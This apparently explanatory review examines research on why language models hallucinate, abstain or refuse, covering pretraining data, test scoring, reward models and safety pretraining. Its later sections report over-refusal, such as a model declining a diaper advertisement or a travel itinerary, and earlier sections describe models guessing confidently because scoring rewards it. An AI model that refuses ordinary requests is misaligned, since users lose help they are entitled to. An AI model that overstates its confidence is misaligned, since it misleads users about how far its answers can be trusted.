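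Models can also express uncertainty when asked. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. It also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. As with the corrections that follow "Wait", a model can have this ability without tending to use it.

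### Base models that do abstain

Some base models abstain fairly often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that have no definite answer, including questions about the future, questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary details. The Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 44% of them, and the one with 70 billion abstained on 49%. The chat version of the smaller model abstained on 66%.

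Kirichenko and colleagues defined abstention broadly to include correcting a false premise, asking for clarification or offering several points of view, all of which Chen and colleagues' keywords might miss. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and checked its accuracy (88%) only on answers from chat models. Base models often stray from the question, which a judge could mistake for abstention. The judge's instructions also included a label for whether the model should abstain, which may have inflated the score. The true rate for base models could be well below 44%, though it is unlikely to be near zero.

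The type of question probably matters as much as the size of the model. Nobody knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and writers who discuss the subject say so, which means a model can learn from ordinary text to answer "not yet decided". But people who don't know an obscure artist's date of birth write nothing about it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that base models will admit ignorance more readily when nobody knows the answer than when some people do. The contrast between Llama's 44% and Pythia's zero on invented artists fits this prediction, but the models, prompts and scoring all differed.

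Llama 3.1 may also have learned to say "I do not know" from chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models may have trained on other models' output, which can include many polite admissions of ignorance. The behavior would then still come from the pretraining text, but from parts written by post-trained chatbots. This is not a concern for GPT-2, which predates those chatbots.

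### Adding the link during pretraining

In September 2026, *It's All Training* directly tested whether models need a separate stage of training to learn to admit ignorance. The AI company PleIAs and several universities trained models only by next-token prediction, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The corpus, SYNTH, consists of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, much of it questions and answers based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One in five of these questions was absurd, ambiguous or otherwise lacked a straightforward answer, and was answered with a refusal, correction or hedge.

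The largest model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. The researchers asked it about people and things whose articles were used to build its corpus, and about others whose articles were not. It abstained on 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. It abstained on 74% of subjects whose names never appeared in the corpus. A chat model trained on web text, with the same number of parameters in use per token, abstained on only 7% of the second group. However, its training text probably covered many of those subjects, and it was usually right when it answered.

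SYNTH also marks claims in its reasoning as certain or uncertain. For a 321-million-parameter model, the source articles supported an average of 35% of the facts when the reasoning was mostly confident and 25% when it was mostly uncertain. For a 56-million-parameter model, the markers had no relation to accuracy. The larger model is almost exactly the size of the Classical Chinese model, so a lack of parameters can't explain why the Classical Chinese model's expressions of doubt didn't match what it knew. However, the larger SYNTH model trained on far more text.

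So Chen and colleagues are wrong if "explicit training" means a separate stage after pretraining. SYNTH is consistent with their claim if the term means examples that deliberately connect doubt to questions without a good answer, because the corpus had many of those, and post-trained models helped write them. The corpus may also have avoided the mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's. Its imaginary author knows roughly what is in 58,000 articles, and the model has had a chance to learn the same material, so a model that imitates the author's limits is close to stating its own.

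The researchers did not train a version without the hedged answers, so it is unclear how much of the abstention those answers caused. A better comparison would keep the same number of hedges but attach them to questions at random. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained this way would say "I do not know" just as often overall, but no more often about unfamiliar subjects than about familiar ones.

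The model also abstained on one in five subjects that its training had covered, so it gave no answer to some questions it might have got right. Fine-tuning models to abstain has a similar drawback. According to *DeclineCraft* (2026), these models abstain correctly more often but answer fewer questions.

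## How later training and test scoring affect stated confidence

When a base model answers a question many times, the spread of answers can accurately reflect its uncertainty even though each answer sounds sure. According to the rarity hypothesis, this happens because writers seldom admit ignorance where the model lacks knowledge. The strongest rival explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that pretraining would produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even from an error-free corpus with plenty of admissions of ignorance. In their account, these falsehoods survive post-training because developers judge models by tests on which "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They first made this case in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.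 Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

### Writing an answer and judging one

The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

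error rate in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives the accepted statements with their share of the training text. It is zero if the two are equal.

For example, suppose the model has no information about a certain person's birthday, and the text always answers this question with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has learned only that birthdays are dates gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the sorter rejects everything, including the right date, and gets half of the test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

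A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula allows for this. The model's δ is 1 because it gives all its probability to a reply that never follows this question in the text. It avoids falsehoods by doing badly at the pretraining task. The theorem therefore shows that models which fit their text closely will hallucinate wherever they can't tell true statements from false ones, but not that all language models must hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also says that hallucination is avoidable, since a model can always abstain.

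Some errors that the formula covers come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it came earlier. It therefore gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it trains on. Current models miscount letters for a similar reason, since they process tokens rather than letters.

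### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate roughly how many errors a model will make on facts that follow no pattern. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A model trained on this corpus can't have learned those birthdays. If it fits the text, it will still give dates for them about as often as writers do, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. A base model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because corpora mention capitals repeatedly.

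Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm this relationship. They add that it doesn't explain why models have often invented book and article references, even though authors publicize their work and most references appear in several places. They suggest that these errors occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Rarity also matters in this account, but it is the rarity of facts rather than of admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that adding abstentions to the corpus and removing its errors would get rid of most hallucinations.

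This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which models don't say "I don't know" because they have seldom seen the phrase, and a smaller one for the form that depends on conditional rates. In the mathematical model behind the birthday result, each question has some fixed probability of being answered in the text and otherwise gets an abstention, and the theorem counts only one-off facts that the text states. If writers abstained on exactly the questions that come up once, the count would be zero and the theorem would predict no hallucinations. Ordinary writers can't do this because they don't know what else is in the corpus. Someone who builds a corpus from scratch can get closer, as PleIAs did with SYNTH, whose imaginary author knows about as much as the model has had a chance to learn. On both accounts, then, adding admissions of ignorance without regard to what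 the model knows would help very little.

### Why a 10% guess beats silence

Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain where pretraining left it guessing. It often hasn't, and the second half of the argument is that test scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

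A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence, and the 10% guess now loses 2.6 points on average.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Value of a 10% guess | Value of a 60% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
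|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would score about 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would score 5 or 6.

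Counting only right answers can hide how often a model gives wrong ones. Of two small OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by almost five points under this scoring on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. For the bottom row of the table, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in its prompt that only right answers would earn credit.

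| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that wrong answers cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

The instruction raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered by about 62 percentage points, but raised the share it got right by only about 6. If its other answers stayed the same, its extra guesses were right around 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the questions it had chosen to answer before. This suggests it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Since one added instruction was enough to stop it from abstaining, a model can be good at judging when to abstain and still guess whenever guessing seems to be wanted.

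Kalai and colleagues propose that test-setters state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. When they tried this with four larger models, the models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to make up for their overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

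The scoring argument is convincing about what the tests reward, but it explains less well how particular models came to behave as they do, because benchmark scores aren't the same as training rewards. A developer could penalize wrong answers in training and accept a slightly lower place on the leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence every choice a developer makes, including which data to use and which version to release. This seems likely, but they didn't train any models to test it.

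### Raters who prefer confident answers

Human raters can discourage hedging as well. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked chat models factual questions and found that they rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models were overconfident, and on average 47% of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. Zhou and colleagues also examined the human preference data that developers use in post-training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

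Raters might have good reasons for some of their preference for confident answers. Hedged answers are often worse, because people and models both hedge more when they know less. Developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices, then use its scores in place of the raters' judgments during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that these reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were.

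Reinforcement learning can amplify a mild preference for confident answers into a large change in behavior. Suppose that raters choose the confident one of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Under the usual formula, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of a confident answer over a hedged one grow by a factor of e^(0.405/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, and a model that used to hedge in 20% of its answers would now hedge in 0.4%. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a behavior that was fairly common in a base model could almost disappear even if the corpus contained plenty of it.

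Comparisons of base models with the assistants built from them suggest that post-training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions averaged less than one percentage point before post-training and about seven afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on short answers, but that instruction training with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

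Worse calibration in this sense isn't always a loss. A base model that gets 30% of the birthdays in some group right, and samples each of its answers with a probability of 30%, is calibrated but wrong most of the time. A model trained to abstain on all of them would no longer match its training text, so Kalai and colleagues expect well-behaved assistants to be poorly calibrated. A reader needs the model to express suitable doubt about the answers it does give.

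The effect of post-training on abstention depends on what the training rewards. In the study by Kirichenko and colleagues, the chat version of the smaller Llama 3.1 model abstained more often than its base model, but further training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Reasoning models usually train on problems that have a definite answer and earn a reward only for finding it, which encourages guessing.

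Fine-tuning examples can teach guessing too, without raters or rewards. When a person writes an example answer containing a fact the model never learned, training on that answer teaches the model to make claims it has no basis for. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

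### Training a model to abstain

If scoring and raters are the main obstacle, a model should abstain once its training rewards abstaining. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, December 2024) describes an early method that used no rewards. It added a token, [IDK], to a model's vocabulary and continued training the model to predict text. When the model's most likely next token was wrong, the training goal moved some of the probability to [IDK]. The resulting models expressed uncertainty in places where they would previously have made mistakes, and lost only a little knowledge.

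This method trains the model to express doubt where the model itself makes mistakes, rather than where a human writer lacked knowledge. With the [IDK] token, the model expresses doubt at a high rate in the cases it gets wrong, a pattern that no collection of human writing could supply. Because the method still uses next-token prediction, it supports the idea that missing examples are part of the problem, provided that "examples" means cases matched to the particular model.

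More recent methods mostly change the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, and rewarded abstentions more than wrong answers. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is close to a direct test of the scoring argument, because the two kinds of training differ mainly in their rewards.

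Another approach is to have the model keep answering but state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that result and the stated confidence. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average if the model states 10% confidence, but loses 0.63 if it states 90%. The model scores highest by finding the right answer and stating its actual chance of being right. Calibration improved with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

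Transfer to new topics is usually less complete. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying it. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Retractions had a similar problem. Llama learned from one narrow set of questions to reject its answers in general, whether they were right or wrong. A model that has learned when to abstain on history questions may have learned something about its own uncertainty, or just that questions about obscure nobles are risky. Only tests on unrelated subjects can distinguish the two.

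When models abstain, they nearly always lose some right answers. Kalai and colleagues give unusually clear figures for this, using a method that requires no training. They had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the reply became "I don't know". The table shows how the shares of right and wrong answers changed. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from their reported scores with and without a penalty.

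| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the method, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a trade most users would probably accept. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. All four models score lower with the method on a test that counts only right answers, so a developer who looks only at that score would leave the method out. The SYNTH model and the fine-tuned models described in *DeclineCraft* also lost right answers.

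### From 4% to 59%

Models released in autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 3,000 factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't answer correctly.

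Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

A low rate doesn't make a model the best choice for every purpose. The next table applies the penalties from the scoring argument to three of these models. The shares are approximate because they are partly based on rounded scores.

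| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first when there is no penalty for wrong answers, Carbon when each wrong answer deducts 1 or 3 points, and Argon when each deducts 9. Someone brainstorming for a pub quiz should want a different model from someone checking a drug dose, or the same model with different instructions.

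One model guesses fifteen times as often as another, which is strong evidence that the shortage of "I don't know" in web text doesn't determine how often a finished model abstains. The developers keep their corpora secret, but they very probably all use much of the same public web, where writers seldom admit ignorance. This shared shortage can't explain such a large difference between models, so something that differs between the companies must matter more.

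Changes between models from the same company suggest the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on the original version of the test fell from 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with similar accuracy. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). So neither reduction meant fewer right answers. Argon's very low rate may have meant fewer, because it got 50% of the questions right on the same version of the test, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 below GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

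These results don't show what the base models do. Argon's base model might guess as often as any other, and post-training might account for the whole difference. Or Google might have put abstentions into a late stage of pretraining, as PleIAs did. A new version of a model can also come with a new corpus, so even the drop from 88% to 50% can't be attributed to post-training. The hypothesis about base models could still be true, but the spread is very strong evidence that later stages can repair the gap.

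The rates can also change with the test's questions and instructions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Argon's rate went from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Instructions can have an even larger effect. By the same definition, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA was about 25%, but it rose to about 98% when the model was told that wrong answers carried no penalty. A 55-point difference between two companies' models is smaller than the change this instruction made to one model's rate.

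A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Argon's 4% is more impressive because it also answers nearly half of the questions correctly, and about 96% of the answers it gives are right.

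Some scoring has since changed in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it gave one point for a right answer, subtracted one for a wrong answer and gave zero for abstaining. Accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With these weights, guessing can lower a model's rank. If Argon guessed on another 1% of the questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, its higher accuracy would add 0.01 points to the index and its higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.09.

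The large reductions at Google and OpenAI came after this test launched, as the scoring argument would lead us to expect. But many other things changed in the same year, and OpenAI's rate went back up from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the index already penalized wrong guesses by then.

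## Declining a request

Refusing a request differs from saying "I do not know" because a model that refuses could have carried out the request. Clear examples of refusal are probably scarce in web text. Someone who would rather not explain how to make a weapon usually doesn't write a page about it, so the pages that exist come from people who chose to help. If base models seldom refuse, they may have had too few examples to learn from, or they may have learned to refuse but need a stronger cue than the request alone.

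### Whether base models refuse

Two papers, both co-authored by Neel Nanda, gave different answers to whether base models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) stated that they do not, although it found a related pattern in base models' activations. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how often base models refuse.

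Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the answers that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

Later measurements vary widely. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues used a similar count on the base version of Llama 3.1. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports on a model from the open OLMo family.

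| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Same model after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | 90% |
| LLaMA 1 7B alone | about half | not given separately |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 98% |
| Pythia 12B | 13% | no chat version tested |
| OLMo | few | nearly all |

The studies used different requests and prompt formats, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. The format alone can change the result. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", although that description doesn't mention refusing.

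Pythia's 100% refusal rate is less impressive than it looks. Pythia often wrote nonsense, and many of its replies were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. Without the same test on harmless requests, it is hard to tell whether Pythia was refusing only harmful requests or everything. Still, base models can refuse, though how often they do depends heavily on the text around the request.

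### Chatbot transcripts and other possible sources

Newer base models could have learned refusals, like admissions of ignorance, from chatbot output, since people began posting ChatGPT conversations online after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Consistent with this, many refusals by Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, both released later, read like a chatbot's.

LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT, as does Pythia's, which dates from 2020. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT transcripts can't be necessary for refusal, though they may explain its style. LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Llama 3.1, whose corpus is much newer, refused less often than LLaMA 1. The two tests differed too much for a proper comparison, but the results don't suggest that more transcripts lead to more refusals.

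Kissane and colleagues did not count the transcripts in any corpus, and they say their results don't settle the question. To settle it, researchers would need to train two models on the same web text, one with the transcripts included and one with them removed.

Readers of the study suggested other sources. Alibaba reports that Qwen2's pretraining text included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the same could be true of Qwen1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. Filtering can raise the share of harmful requests that are declined without adding any refusals. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which people answer 900 and decline 100. If a filter removes 800 of the answered requests, the share declined rises from 10% to 50%.

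Another suggested explanation for the incompetent refusals was that "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is extremely common online, but nobody gave a count. The phrase's frequency also wouldn't explain why base models refused so many more harmful requests than harmless ones, unless the harmful ones were also harder. They may have been, since the harmless requests came from a set of mostly simple tasks. Equally obscure harmless requests would make a better comparison.

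One commenter thought a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". This is a version of the expert-author explanation, in which the model refuses because the character it is writing would refuse. It fits Pythia's reaction to the description of a polite assistant. Changing only the name of the role would be an easy test.

### What post-training changes

Researchers can find a model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Tsui used the same kind of subtraction for conversational role. Adding the refusal direction to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request. When Kissane and colleagues added it to the three base models, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. For Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, a direction taken from the chat model also worked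 in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something already there. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear.

Du and colleagues compared the directions themselves and came to a different conclusion. Post-training left the truthfulness direction, computed from the difference between activations on true and false statements, almost unchanged. A probe trained on Llama 3.1's base model sorted true from false statements in the post-trained model about as well as one trained on the post-trained model itself. But the refusal directions of the base and post-trained models had little in common. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

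The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Kissane and colleagues mostly moved directions from chat models to base models, and Du and colleagues agree that this works. Moving them from base models to chat models often fails, though the base model's direction did make a version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests. A base model that refuses one harmful request in five also gives a poor estimate of a refusal direction, because the difference between its averages may mostly reflect the subject of the requests. A plausible reading is that the base model can already turn a strong enough signal into a refusal, and post-training changes what produces the signal.

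Fine-tuning examples seem to be enough to teach a model to decline requests, without human raters. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the OLMo model refused nearly all the harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. The later stages largely kept the refusal direction that fine-tuning had produced.

Getting a model to decline also takes very few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones with safe answers. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with only 2% to 3% of the requests in one harmful test set. Without fine-tuning, it complied with 4% to 6% when the prompt contained five worked exchanges, two of them about safety. As with Llama in Countdown, the model probably lacked only a reliable trigger.

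### Putting refusals into the pretraining text

Refusals that a model learns late in training can also fade when developers later train it for something else. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusals last by including them in the pretraining corpus. They trained a classifier to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They then used a language model to rewrite harmful pages in a safer form, which produced more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

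The researchers turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into a set of dialogues called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests something else. The researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so that declining was not tied to one kind of speaker. They also rewrote the dialogues as articles, which they call moral education.

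The base models had 1.7 billion parameters. Given the beginning of a harmful text, the one trained on ordinary data produced a harmful continuation 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the one trained on the new data. This test doesn't strictly measure refusal, because a model that drifts to a safer subject gets the same score as one that declines.

Both models then had the same kind of fine-tuning, including examples of refusal, and both complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference between them returned when the researchers fine-tuned them further on primary-school maths problems. The table shows how often models with different pretraining text complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

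| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. A filter this strict removes harmful requests along with the answers, so the corpus has no examples of what should follow such a request. Similarly, the clean maths puzzles had no examples of what should follow an error. The result is also weak evidence against filtering as the reason Gemma 2 refuses, although Google may have used a milder filter.

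Adding the refusal dialogues reduced compliance by 8.5 percentage points, and adding moral education reduced it by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues say that moral education "brings the largest gain", but their figures show a larger reduction from the refusal dialogues. The order could matter, since each addition may help less when others are already there. Every step also added more text about harm, so it is unclear how much of the 8.5-point reduction came from the examples of declining. Testing dialogues that explain the same dangers without declining would help separate the effect of those examples from the effect of more text about harm.

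The best result, about 8%, needed two more changes. The researchers scattered a warning token through harmful passages during pretraining, and when the model wrote an answer, they used a search procedure to discard the continuations most likely to lead to that token. Models that first met the token in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the maths. For this method, fine-tuning was enough to produce the behavior, but starting in pretraining made it last longer.

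### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that cleaning up a corpus isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To show this, they built a small world of invented drugs and their effects. In that world, it is always acceptable to ask what a drug does, even if the drug causes heart failure, but not to ask which drug causes heart failure, because the person asking that wants to hurt someone.

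Removing the forbidden kind of text from the corpus didn't remove the model's ability to give harmful answers, since it could reverse the facts it had learned. After fine-tuning on harmless questions, it gave harmful answers 43% of the time. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%, since questions about a drug's side effects require the same facts that someone could use to misuse it.

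Li and colleagues therefore left the harmless text in and trained the model to judge it. They divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier added the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each one. The document ended after an "Unsafe" label. In the artificial world, this reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

They also used the method on real web text, training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. In one test, the ordinary base model produced harmful completions for 9.89% of the prompts. The rate fell to 2.92% with the verdicts, and to 1.01% when each verdict also came with a short hint linking one passage to the next. The prompts came from Maini and colleagues, whose own ordinary base model of the same size produced harmful completions for 44% of them. The corpus or the scoring must make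 a large difference, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

The verdicts are also a good example of a high conditional rate. Ordinary writers hardly ever judge the paragraph they just wrote, but in this corpus a judgment follows every passage. However, what the model learned is closer to stopping than to declining, because it can break off a harmful text without telling anyone that it won't help.

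Ordinary fine-tuning removed the habit. In one stress test, a model trained without verdicts complied with 64% of harmful requests, and a model trained with verdicts only in pretraining complied with 65%. The rate was 18% with verdicts only in fine-tuning and 7% with verdicts in both stages. The Qwen model similarly lost its backtracking when it was trained on bare answers.

Pretraining on verdicts also made the model better at recognizing harmful answers. It caught 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model that learned verdicts only in fine-tuning. Precision, the share of "Unsafe" verdicts that were right, fell from 98% to 95%. For every 100 harmful answers in the test, the model caught about 11 more and wrongly flagged about three more harmless ones, so some of the improvement came with a greater tendency to label answers unsafe.

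### Refusing harmless requests

A model can look safe because it refuses too much. In its introduction, *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its test on 300 such requests about sensitive subjects found no increase.

Li and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, on 300 everyday requests and found what they call severe over-refusal. When asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, SafeLM replied that this was not a culturally appropriate way to plan a trip. It also declined to write an advertisement for diapers, apparently because the product was for children. Its answers counted as helpful 89% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model and 96% for the model with verdicts. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13%, less than half the score of either other model.

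It is too early to blame the refusal dialogues for both gaps, because SafeLM also had different fine-tuning data, which could account for part of each. A judge also preferred SafeLM's answers to a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model, so SafeLM was often the better assistant when it did answer.

Kim and Kim give better evidence on the cause, because they changed only how the safe answers were written. A typical safe answer begins with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. They made versions with only the refusal, only the reason, or both, and tested models trained on each version on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" There were two test sets of each kind, and the results below, for Llama 3.1 8B, show a range where the two differ.

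| Safe answers used in fine-tuning | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2% | 39–41% |
| Stock refusal only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4–5% | 72–80% |

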